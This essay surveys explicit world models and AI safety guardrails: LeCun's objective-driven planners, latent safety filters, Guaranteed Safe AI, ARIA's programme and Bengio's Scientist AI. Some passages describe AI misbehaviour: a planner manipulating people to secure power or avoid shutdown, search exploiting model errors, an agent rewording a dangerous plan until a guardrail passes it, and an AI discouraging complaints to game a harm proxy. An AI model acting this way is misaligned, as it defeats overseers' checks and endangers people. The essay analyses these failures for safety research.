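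A world model made only of rules can be less accurate than a trained neural network, but the rules can still correct some of the network's mistakes. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) tested predictions in PlanCraft, an environment based on Minecraft's crafting recipes. On tasks of medium difficulty, the rules alone were right 86.8% of the time, a neural model 93.1% and a combination of the two 96.6%. Six general language models scored between 60.3% and 72.4%.

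Lee reports that the controller also did worse than earlier policies on the same tasks. It is a much smaller system, and the result comes from a single training run, so its symbols may not be the cause. But the readable versions were the most successful in the grid games and the block-stacking tasks, where the researchers could list everything that mattered. The experiments suggest that readability does little harm to performance, or even improves it, when the chosen concepts and rules cover the task, and that it does more harm the more they leave out.

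### The dispute over hand-chosen concepts

The strongest practical argument for choosing concepts by hand is that a person can correct them one at a time, as with the man in the dark coat and the missing door. Choosing concepts by hand can also reduce the data a model needs. The grid-game model needed only 50 recordings because it didn't have to learn from examples that walls don't move.

Gary Marcus, who has defended symbols in AI since the 1990s, argues that they help with unfamiliar cases. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. When it then receives a number ending in 1, it still outputs a 0 at the end, because its training never required anything else. The rule "output = input" works for every number because it contains a variable. LeWorldModel's trouble with red canvases is a failure of the same general kind. But a rule helps only if the system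 reads the input correctly. A robot that fails to recognise a red block can't apply a rule about blocks to it.

Labelling concepts takes a lot of time. The X-ray task used 36,369 images with ten concepts each, or 363,690 labels. At five seconds per label, these would take an expert about 500 hours. An hour of video at ten frames a second, with 20 concepts, would need 720,000 labels. The bird task needed far fewer labelling decisions. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that all photographs of a species have the same concept labels, so 200 species and 112 concepts require 22,400 decisions instead of 1.3 million. But the label for wing colour then stays the same even when a branch hides the wing, so the model learns to infer the colour from the species rather than from the wing itself.

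Some methods require less labelling. A network can learn from labels for whole recordings, as in the grid games, or developers can add concepts to a trained network with a small labelled set. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) calls labelling every concept for every example infeasible and instead asks people only for the labels likely to be most informative.

Missing concepts are a harder problem, because people can't label a concept they haven't thought of. Rodney Brooks made a related objection in 1990. He argued that the right symbolic description of a scene depends on the task, and that in symbolic AI the researchers usually decided what to describe. A cup, for example, can be a container, an obstacle or something that breaks. *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) still treats describing the environment's state as the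 central challenge in building an explicit model.

Learned features avoid this choice. They replaced hand-designed features in image recognition more than a decade ago, and DINO-WM plans with features learned without labels. The systems in this section also use neural networks for perception, so the dispute is mostly about the point at which named variables should replace learned features.

For cars, engineers have so far put that boundary quite early. The most autonomous cars rely on explicitly built world models, as LeCun acknowledged in his ECCV talk. In the version published by 雷峰网 (Leiphone), he added that companies such as Wayve are trying to learn the whole task end to end, but that this approach is not ready yet. Driving is unusually well suited to hand-chosen concepts. A company can spread the cost of labelling over a whole fleet, and the traffic code already names most of what matters,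 whereas a household robot has no such code to start from.

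## Controlling a planning system through its objectives

LeCun expects machines that plan with a world model to be easier to control than language models. In a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*, he called language models uncontrollable and proposed systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Their planner minimises a task objective, which measures how far a predicted state is from the goal. It also minimises guardrail objectives, which LeCun describes as immutable terms that ensure safety. The argument has three premises:

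1. The system acts only by searching for actions that minimise its stated costs.
2. These costs include guardrails that learning cannot change.
3. The planner cannot return a plan that breaks a guardrail.

If all three are true, engineers control the system by writing its objectives and don't have to train it afterwards to behave well. LeCun notes that the procedure is identical to model predictive control, in which engineers have long set limits on temperatures, pressures and speeds. But those engineers usually wrote their models themselves and knew what each variable meant, which isn't the case with a learned model.

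### Constraints and penalties

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray past a person. With a hard constraint, its planner solves this problem:

minimise T(a) subject to d(sₜ) ≥ 0.5 for every t

Here a is a sequence of actions, T(a) is the time it takes in seconds, and d(sₜ) is the distance to the person, in metres, in the predicted state sₜ. With a penalty, the planner instead minimises a single sum:

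T(a) + w · max(0, 0.5 − d)

In this version, d is the smallest distance along the route, and the weight w is how many seconds each missing metre counts for.

| Plan | Time | Predicted distance | Cost with w = 5 | Cost with w = 10 | Actual distance if predictions are 0.2 m too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 0.2 m | 5.5 | 7 | 0 m |
| B | 6 s | 0.6 m | 6 | 6 | 0.4 m |
| C | 9 s | 1.2 m | 9 | 9 | 1.0 m |

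The hard constraint rules out A, so the planner picks B, the faster of the other two. A penalty with a weight of 10 leads to the same choice, but with a weight of 5 the planner picks A. Even a weight of 10 would fail if a blocked corridor lengthened B and C to 20 and 25 seconds, because A would then have the lowest cost, 7.

LeCun's diagrams show guardrails as cost terms, which makes them penalties. The third premise then holds only if the penalties are weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh them. Hard constraints can leave the planner with no plan to return. For example, if the person walks up to the robot and stands 0.3 metres away, every plan may break the rule, including standing still. Engineers therefore need to provide a fallback such as braking.

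Both versions check only predictions. If the predictor overestimates every distance by 0.2 metres, B passes the check but brings the robot within 0.4 metres of the person. Engineers can add a margin by requiring a predicted distance of 0.7 metres, which would select C, although C takes three seconds longer. To choose the margin, they need to know how large the errors can get. LeCun also suggests planning for the worst case when the outcome is uncertain. If B leaves 0.6 metres when the person stands still but only 0.3 when the person steps back, a worst-case planner rejects it. This protects only against outcomes that the model treats as possible.

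### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that compares many routes acts on harmful errors more often than the accuracy of a single prediction suggests. Suppose 100 fast routes all pass the person at 0.4 metres, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A fast route passes the check only if the model overestimates its distance by at least 10 centimetres, which happens 2.3% of the time. But if the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 routes passes the check. The planner then returns a forbidden route, because every safe route is slower.

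Similar routes tend to have similar errors, so 100 routes usually give fewer than 100 independent chances. But the cross-entropy method and gradient descent both steer the search towards plans with a low predicted cost, even if the predictions become less accurate as the search proceeds. The VizDoom controller exploited its model in this way. A more thorough search with the same predictor can make the problem worse. So even with hard constraints, the third premise holds only in a weaker form: the planner cannot return a plan that it predicts will break a guardrail.

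### Whether the costs express what people want

A planner that predicts perfectly can still do harm if its cost function is wrong. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the safety of designs like LeCun's, makes this objection in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that the intrinsic cost could include hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and praise.

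Byrnes argues that the first three work against human control. If the machine is penalized for a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, then a plan to secure its own power supply scores well, even if the plan involves manipulating people. Removing these penalties would not solve the problem, because control over resources and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

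The social drives are meant to counteract this, but the paper doesn't say how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain, a network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would freeze it inside the cost module. People strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip, praising the machine for keeping it running, might then score very well. The machine could also find that films with certain odd textures get absurdly high scores from the network. As with the 100 fast routes, a search finds these cases because the score is wrong.

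LeCun's general answer to such fears is that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that AI safety is an engineering problem like aviation safety. The first point doesn't answer Byrnes, because a machine without that drive can still seek control as a means to some other goal. How much Byrnes's objection matters depends on what the machine can do and how far ahead it plans. A robot arm that plans a few movements of its gripper can't manipulate anyone. The objection is therefore weak for current JEPA planners but serious for the human-level systems LeCun hopes to build.

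The critic makes the system harder to control through stated costs, because it learns its part of the cost from experience. Suppose a robot has only ever used working chargers. Its critic may have learned to give a low cost to being near any charger, working or not. The robot may then wait beside a broken charger until its battery is empty, even though nobody gave it the goal of being near chargers. So the first premise is not true of the 2022 architecture, in which the system minimises stated costs plus a learned estimate of future ones.

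### Safety filters in learned representations

Researchers have tested guardrails on learned representations mostly in the form of safety filters, which check each action that a policy, a planner or a person proposes and replace it if it is too risky. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built a filter for failures that are hard to define in a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. People labelled camera images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learned to give failures a negative score. A second network then learned a safety value V inside the world model's predictions:

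V(s) = min(ℓ(s), maxₐ V(P(s, a)))

V is negative if failure is unavoidable, even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a robot has jerked the bag upwards but no sweets have fallen out, so ℓ is 1. If continuing leads to a state with a value of −1 and slowing down leads to one with a value of −0.5, the present value is min(1, −0.5) = −0.5, using the better of the two. If slowing down led to a state with a value of 0.4, the robot could still avoid spilling the sweets. The filter predicts the result of the proposed action, and if the value of that result is too low, it substitutes the action with the best safety value.

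On a simple simulated car, the filter used camera images and avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where this was possible. A comparison filter that received the car's exact position avoided it from 246. A harder simulated task was to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The policy's training had already penalized knocking over red blocks. SQRL, an earlier kind of filter, estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation and blocks the action if that risk is above a chosen limit.

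| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty alone was not enough, since the policy lifted the block even when doing so knocked over another block. The new filter reduced violations and still let the robot do its job. Each row covers 50 trials, so part of the improvement could be chance.

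Nakamura and colleagues then used DINO-WM to build a filter for a real robot arm. A policy trained on unsafe ways of lifting a bag of sweets spilled some in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 trials with the filter and one in 15 without it. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the training bags. The researchers say that the method offers no formal assurance and can only prevent failures that the world model can predict.

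A new rule would normally require retraining the safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this need with a filter that accepts new rules while the robot is running, each given as an image of the situation to avoid. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the rule.

### Rules about things the encoder has dropped

A filter can only act on what the representation contains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated vehicle that must not overheat. The filter learned to drive the vehicle quickly out of a hot region when it had an infrared camera, but with only an ordinary camera it learned to keep the vehicle inside, where the camera would show no evidence of failure even though the vehicle was overheating.

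In that case the ordinary camera couldn't measure heat. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied an obstacle that was visible in the images. A planner pushes a ball through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. A filter has to refuse any push that would lead the ball to hit a wall or the block, and brake instead. The world model is a JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. The researchers compared three filters. The first reads the planner's representation. For the second, they added safety labels to the world model's training. For the third, they trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone.

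They set each filter's threshold with a method called conformal calibration. The program scores hundreds of unsafe actions kept out of training and sets the threshold so that only about 2% pass. New unsafe actions from the same distribution then also pass about 2% of the time. All three filters met this target, but they differed in other ways.

| Filter reads | Collisions with the block it fails to predict | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact with wall / block |
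|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 37% / 11% |
| Planner's representation | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% | 39% | 1% / 3% |
| Representation trained jointly with labels | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% | 32% | 0% / 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% | 72% | 6% / 1% |

The scene pairs are the most direct test. Each of the 600 pairs had the same ball and the same push, but the block's position made the push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's representation classified both scenes the same way in every pair, because the encoder had dropped almost all information about the block. A better classifier could not have fixed this. For the same reason, an engineer could write "stay away from the block" into this planner's objectives, but the planner could not apply the rule.

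The block never moves during a run, so it is easy to predict, but the encoder dropped it because nothing in the training loss rewarded keeping it. The filter still met its 2% target because most unsafe actions led to a wall, and the ball's position is enough to predict those. So an average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of danger.

The separate encoder largely solved the problem. Its filter removed most of the contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, although more runs ended at a wall than with the other filters. This filter also used a different classifier in the planner runs, trained together with its encoder. Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment and one world model. They also set the thresholds using random actions, so the 2% guarantee doesn't cover actions that a planner selects, and a planner may well favour the unsafe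 actions that the filter wrongly allows.

### When the world model is wrong

Even if the representation contains the right concept, the predictor can be wrong about what an action will do. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that safety filters may confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. They propose estimating the model's uncertainty and treating very uncertain predictions as unsafe.

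This works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a simulated road. In that zone, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Seo and colleagues' filter measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. In this test, the predictors all made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

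Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted state with the state the encoder computes from the next image. Recent errors determine a radius around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius. Suppose the filter intervenes when this value is below 0.15, and the predicted state has a value of 0.4. On dry road, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.35, so the car continues. On the slippery patch, the errors grow, the wider radius includes a state with a value of 0.05, and the filter takes over.

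The researchers tested their filter on a real robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin. They replayed recordings of failed attempts and gave the world model outdated camera images. Their filter prevented about twice as many failures as the next best filter. In simulation, when they disturbed the world model, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot before it could finish.

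Cao and Bansal use prediction error only to set the radius around the prediction within which the filter looks for a bad outcome. They don't use it to judge a plan, so their results don't conflict with the finding of Maes and colleagues that prediction error doesn't separate successful plans from failed ones. The method has to observe an error before it can respond, which is too late if the accident happens at the first error. Its mathematical guarantee limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails.

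### When the system keeps learning

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the machine's behaviour cannot drift. But if the cost module reads the world model's representation and the encoder keeps learning, the meaning of the module's input can change. Byrnes raised this problem in a reply to a comment on his post. As the rotation example showed, a speed limit on a learned representation depends on weights fitted to one encoder. If further training rotates the representation, the same weights measure something else, even though nobody has changed the guardrail.

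Engineers could freeze the encoder, but then the system couldn't learn to represent new kinds of object. They could instead give the guardrail its own frozen encoder, like the separate one in the maze, and let the planner's encoder keep learning. The guardrail would then keep its meaning, but it would still miss dangers its encoder never learned to represent. One commenter suggested updating the world model slowly enough for people and checking tools to keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture.

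The configurator could also change a guardrail. In the passages Byrnes quotes, the 2022 paper says that outside modifications must not alter the intrinsic cost, but also that the configurator may modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times. The second premise requires that the configurator be unable to change at least the guardrails.

### Guardrails compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes a language model less likely to break a rule, but the basic design has no step that predicts an answer's consequences and rejects the answer if they break the rule. A planner can apply a guardrail to every candidate plan, even in situations missing from the training data. An operator can also raise the minimum distance from 0.5 metres to 1 metre without retraining anything. If the robot still comes too close, engineers can find out whether the prediction, the distance reading or the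 limit was at fault.

The blocks experiment gives some support to this view. The policy had been trained with a penalty for violations, somewhat as a language model is trained on people's ratings. Checking each action lowered its violation rate from 36% to 20%.

However, "not by fine-tuning" is true only of the search, because the encoder, the predictor and the failure classifier all learn from examples. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun objects that fine-tuning can't cover the long tail of unusual questions. Learned guardrails also face a long tail of unusual cases, such as the M&M's bags and the slippery road.

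Developers can also put firm limits around a language model. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever text it produces, and a separate classifier can block an answer before anyone sees it. Such a classifier does much the same job as a safety filter and can fail for similar reasons. None of the experiments described here compares the two approaches on the same task.

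Guardrails are most convincing for quantities that a machine can measure, such as distance, speed and force. Language models can at least try to follow rules that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as not embarrassing a patient. A planner would need a numerical measure of embarrassment, which would probably have to come from another trained network, perhaps a language model.

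## Safety proposals that use a world model to check an AI's actions

LeCun's planner uses its world model to choose actions. In two other research programmes, a separate checker uses a world model to examine actions that another AI proposes. That AI can be a language model or a policy, and nobody has to understand how it works inside. Guaranteed Safe AI aims to prove a limit on the harm the AI can do, while Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI estimates the probability that an action causes harm.

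### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in AI for safety-critical work. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI's policy π:

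- The *world model* m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next.
- The *safety specification* ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy and a world model, such as the probability that a tank never overflows.
- The *verifier* V computes that number or a bound on it.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies within a range that people have declared acceptable. The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers often don't know the exact probabilities. For example, they may know only that a pump fails on somewhere between 1% and 3% of attempts, so the guarantee has to hold for every failure rate in that range.

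Suppose a controller has to keep a tank between 40 and 60 litres. Every minute it reads the level x. If x is below 50, it opens a valve that adds 10 litres over the next minute, and otherwise it keeps the valve shut. People draw off d litres a minute, which can be anything from 2 to 6. The world model is

x′ = x + u − d, with 2 ≤ d ≤ 6

where u is 10 or 0. The tank starts at 50 litres. The proof obligation is to show that no sequence of withdrawals, however long, takes a reading outside the limits. A simulation can try only some of the sequences. A proof can cover them all by finding a range that the level never leaves, and 44 to 58 litres is such a range:

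1. If x is at least 44 but below 50, the valve opens. The next level is at least 44 + 10 − 6 = 48 and less than 50 + 10 − 2 = 58.
2. If x is between 50 and 58, the valve stays shut. The next level is at least 50 − 6 = 44 and at most 58 − 2 = 56.

Either way, the next level is again between 44 and 58, so the controller meets the specification. If a neural network operated the valve, the verifier would also need a proof of what the network does at each level.

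The range from 44 to 58 is a simple example of a certificate. Finding a certificate can take a long search, but checking it takes only a few lines of arithmetic, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that code, not the proof.

LeCun's guardrails apply to the predicted results of each candidate plan. The proof covers every state and withdrawal the model allows, so a planner that searches for loopholes will find none inside the model. The planner can still exploit any difference between the model and the real tank.

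Engineers could instead try to make the AI's policy readable and prove its safety directly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that making a readable world model will be easier in many cases. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down a strong player's policy that briefly. They leave open which approach is easier in any given domain.

### How far people can trust the world model

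Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. They put Bengio's approach at level 2, or higher if the model passes additional checks.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | A policy that imitates drivers |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | LeWorldModel |
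| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | Bengio's approach |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The water tank, after an audit |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A valve model derived from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a program multiplies correctly |

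Level 5 ranks highest because an inaccurate model can't invalidate a claim that holds in every world. But without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and most harm comes from the outputs' effects on the world. Level 4 is also limited, because even a perfect model of physics can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

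A system can use models at different levels, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Language models that write programs, as in WorldCoder, could produce world models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the code. A JEPA with unnamed variables would remain at level 1 even if it predicted very well.

The paper grades specifications and verifiers in the same way. One middle grade of specification uses logic at the top level but uses a neural network to define terms such as "pedestrian", so the proof depends on that network. To earn a strong grade, a verifier must at least be able to calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

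### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The lead author, David Dalrymple, became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has run since mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Some teams would design languages for models, specifications and proofs. One organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would apply the gatekeeper in industry.

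According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on such applications. One Oxford project concerns a power grid in which millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries learn to coordinate. Grid operators have not adopted this kind of learning because it lacks safety guarantees.

In November 2025, ARIA abandoned the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the skills the programme needed would probably be developed without its help. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of industrial projects but let the existing ones finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

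Ammann's new programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) also drops the original political aim. Dalrymple had hoped that successful demonstrations would lead to a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead. The money from the cancelled award funds tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs.

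The programme's first application is now cybersecurity. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still inviting proposals. The next deadline is October 31, 2026, and each "blue team" will receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Blue teams build and verify critical components, which a separate group of teams attacks.

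HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a good precedent for this. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. So far, such proofs have required much more work as systems grow, and ARIA is betting that AI can do that work.

ARIA has produced less about world models of physical or social life. It lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The most concrete models it describes come from SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and is now working with companies to test applications.

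The shift to cybersecurity makes success more likely but less informative about the original idea. A world model for a firewall has to describe the program, the data it may receive and what an attacker can do, which is far easier than modelling a hospital. Verified firewalls would be good evidence that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but they would provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital well enough to prove an AI's actions safe there.

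### Scientist AI

Bengio proposed Scientist AI in 2025 and founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop it. Worden describes the system as having two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available data and assigns each a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions, including what another AI's proposed action would lead to. The system has no goals of its own and does not act on the world. This is the main difference from LeCun's design, whose planner needs a cost function to minimise.

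As a guardrail, the system averages the risk over its theories. If D is the data, T a theory and a the proposed action, then

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T)

Suppose a cleaning robot proposes mixing two products to remove a stain. The first theory, with a probability of 0.9, is that the mixture is safe. It gives a 0.001 chance of harm, for example from a splash. According to the second theory, with a probability of 0.1, the mixture gives off a toxic gas, and the chance of harm is 0.2. The average is

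0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only its most probable theory would have estimated the risk at 0.001 and allowed the action.

More data can change the decision. Suppose someone mixes a few drops under a gas sensor that stays silent 90% of the time if the mixture is safe and 10% of the time if it is toxic. If the sensor stays silent, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by 0.9 and 0.1, giving 0.81 and 0.01, which become 0.988 and 0.012 when rescaled to add up to 1. The average risk falls to about 0.0034, so the guardrail allows the mixture.

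The threshold has to be set carefully because small risks add up. If a robot carries out 100 independent actions, each with a 0.9% risk of harm, every action passes a 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%.

With two theories the calculation is easy, but a realistic problem has far too many to list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to approximate the average. A neural network can learn to draw theories at random in proportion to their probability, or a program can keep a sample of theories and revise it as data arrive. Researchers have implemented both on limited problems, such as inferring which variables in a dataset cause which others and finding patterns in time series. These results support the inference methods, but they don't show that the methods can be used to evaluate the actions of a capable AI agent, which would require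 theories about nearly everything the agent might affect.

The average also covers only the theories the system has generated. If it had never generated a theory in which the mixture is toxic, its estimate would be 0.001, with no sign that anything was missing. More computing brings the sample closer to the right probabilities, but it doesn't help if the system's language can't express the true theory.

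### When the world departs from the model

The proof is about the equation x′ = x + u − d, so it applies to the real tank only while its assumptions hold. If a pipe bursts and takes 12 litres a minute, one of those assumptions becomes false, and the level can fall from 50 to 38 litres in one minute even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own possible errors. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

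(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the tank, ε = 0.0001 gives a guarantee of 99.4% over an hour but only 86.6% over a day of 1,440 minutes. To guarantee 99.9% over a day, engineers would need an ε of about 0.0000007. They can use the formula to work out how reliable the model has to be, but they have to get the value of ε from experience with real pipes.

Their second reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. But a trial in a real building may reveal a problem that nobody thought to model, such as a burst pipe, so proofs can't replace tests. The paper itself recommends using both.

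It also recommends monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. A monitor for the tank could sound an alarm whenever the level falls by more than 6 litres in a minute. After the burst, though, the first alarm would come at 38 litres, already below the limit. Like Cao and Bansal's filter, a monitor helps only if the first sign of error comes before the accident. Engineers can make that more likely by leaving a wider margin.

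### People and institutions

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI safety, objects that people and institutions are hard to model formally. Worden's explanation is that theories in psychology, economics and history have much vaguer limits than a physical theory such as Newton's mechanics, and rarely predict what people will do. Physicists know where a theory like Newton's applies, and it accounts for a great many observations with few assumptions.

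Yet AI can do much of its harm by influencing people. A physical model may be enough to stop a robot from dropping a jug, but not to stop a chatbot from encouraging a user who is in a dangerous state of mind. Worden therefore argues that a guardrail's world model must also cover social and mental life, which he calls a daunting research challenge. Even people often misjudge what others think of them, and an AI may have little evidence about a particular user.

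Worden has built one small part of such a model in conventional software. It covers common ground, the facts that both speakers in a conversation take for granted, which let a listener work out who "he" is in "he will come". Worden can prove that the speaker's and the listener's versions of these facts continue to match. However, understanding a sentence is much easier than predicting how someone will react to it.

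Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model could specify a set of things a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then checks that the system is safe for each of them. A system that passes this check has to be cautious. For example, if the model allows for a pedestrian stepping out at 2 metres a second at any moment, someone a metre from a car's path could be in the way half a second later. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard and immediately, so it would have to slow down for everyone standing at the kerb. Engineers can shrink the set by assuming that adults look before they cross, but the proof then no longer covers those who don't.

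The paper also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the AI's own model could be accurate but unreadable, like the tacit models discussed earlier, and then nobody could audit it.

Worden also requires a tractable theory of the whole system, meaning one simple enough to prove general statements with. A steam locomotive is complicated, but because it runs on rails, its safety case can leave out streets, fields and beaches. Guardrails should confine a neural network in the same way, so that certain things can't happen whatever the network does. In the tank example, the proof doesn't guarantee safety if the AI can also open a second valve that the verifier doesn't account for.

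Dalrymple and colleagues cite methods that prove that a given neural network meets a specification, though some of these methods work only for restricted kinds of network. Worden therefore goes too far in claiming that nobody can prove any general property of a large neural network. But the requirement for the whole system still applies, because a proof about one component doesn't cover the others.

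### Saying what counts as harm

Both programmes need a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. Under their definition, an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the default value depends on the context.

Suppose a care robot forgets a patient's evening medicine, and the patient has a bad night, valued at 0.5. With the medicine, the value would have been 0.9. If the default is an ordinary night, valued at 0.8, the robot has caused harm. But if the default is what would have happened without a robot, and nobody else would have brought the medicine, the default is also 0.5. The outcome is then no worse than the default, so by this definition the robot has done no harm.

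The second default is a realistic choice. Ammann's thesis gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That may suit an AI that can choose not to interfere, but it would excuse neglect by one that people depend on. Mathematics can't settle which default is right, but writing the default down shows people what they disagree about.

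Engineers can avoid the general definition when the task is narrow. They can specify that a car must not hit anyone without specifying how its cameras should recognise a person. But the proof then has to include a limit on how often the cameras miss someone, and that limit has to come from data.

A simple measure used in place of harm can also fail when an AI optimises against it. The number of complaints, for instance, might track harm well until an AI finds ways to discourage people from complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This reduces the incentive to exploit a poor measure but doesn't make the measure more accurate.

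### Turning a predictor into an agent

Scientist AI is supposed to be safe because it has no goals, but a short program could make it part of an agent without changing it. The program could query it for the probability that each of 1,000 actions would achieve some goal, carry out the action with the highest probability, and repeat. A planner consists of a predictor, a cost function and a search, and Scientist AI would supply the predictor, which is the hardest of the three to build.

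A guardrail only needs to answer questions about harm, so its operator can refuse all others and record who asks what. This protects against careless users and outsiders, but not against an operator who wants to turn the model into an agent or a thief who copies it. The system's lack of goals therefore depends on how people run it, and preserving it requires security and rules as well as a good design.

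An agent can exploit a predictor's errors even when the predictor is used only as a guardrail. If the agent can submit unlimited proposals, it can keep rewording a dangerous plan until the guardrail underestimates the risk, much as a planner can pick a route because its model misjudges the distance. Operators can limit the number of attempts or stop the agent after a series of narrowly rejected proposals.

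## What auditors, regulators and affected people could do with an explicit model

An AI system is governable if people other than its developers can examine it, challenge its decisions and have it changed. In practice, auditors test the system before use, and investigators reconstruct accidents. The organisation that uses the system has to explain decisions to the people they affect, who may want to contest them. Engineers correct faults, and courts and insurers decide who is responsible. The table gives a judgement, not a measurement, of how far each sense of "explicit" helps with these tasks.

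| Task | Separate | Decodable | Named | Specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes: auditors can check predictions without moving the machine | Partly: a failed probe warns of missing information | Yes: auditors can count the errors for each concept | Yes: a proof can cover every case in the model |
| Reconstructing an incident | Yes, if the log allows investigators to recover the predictions | Partly: a probe shows what information was present | Yes: investigators can find a wrong value | Yes: investigators can find a wrong rule |
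| Explaining a decision | No | No | Yes | Only if the variables also have names |
| Contesting a decision | No | No | Yes: a person can dispute a value | Partly: disputing a rule may take an expert |
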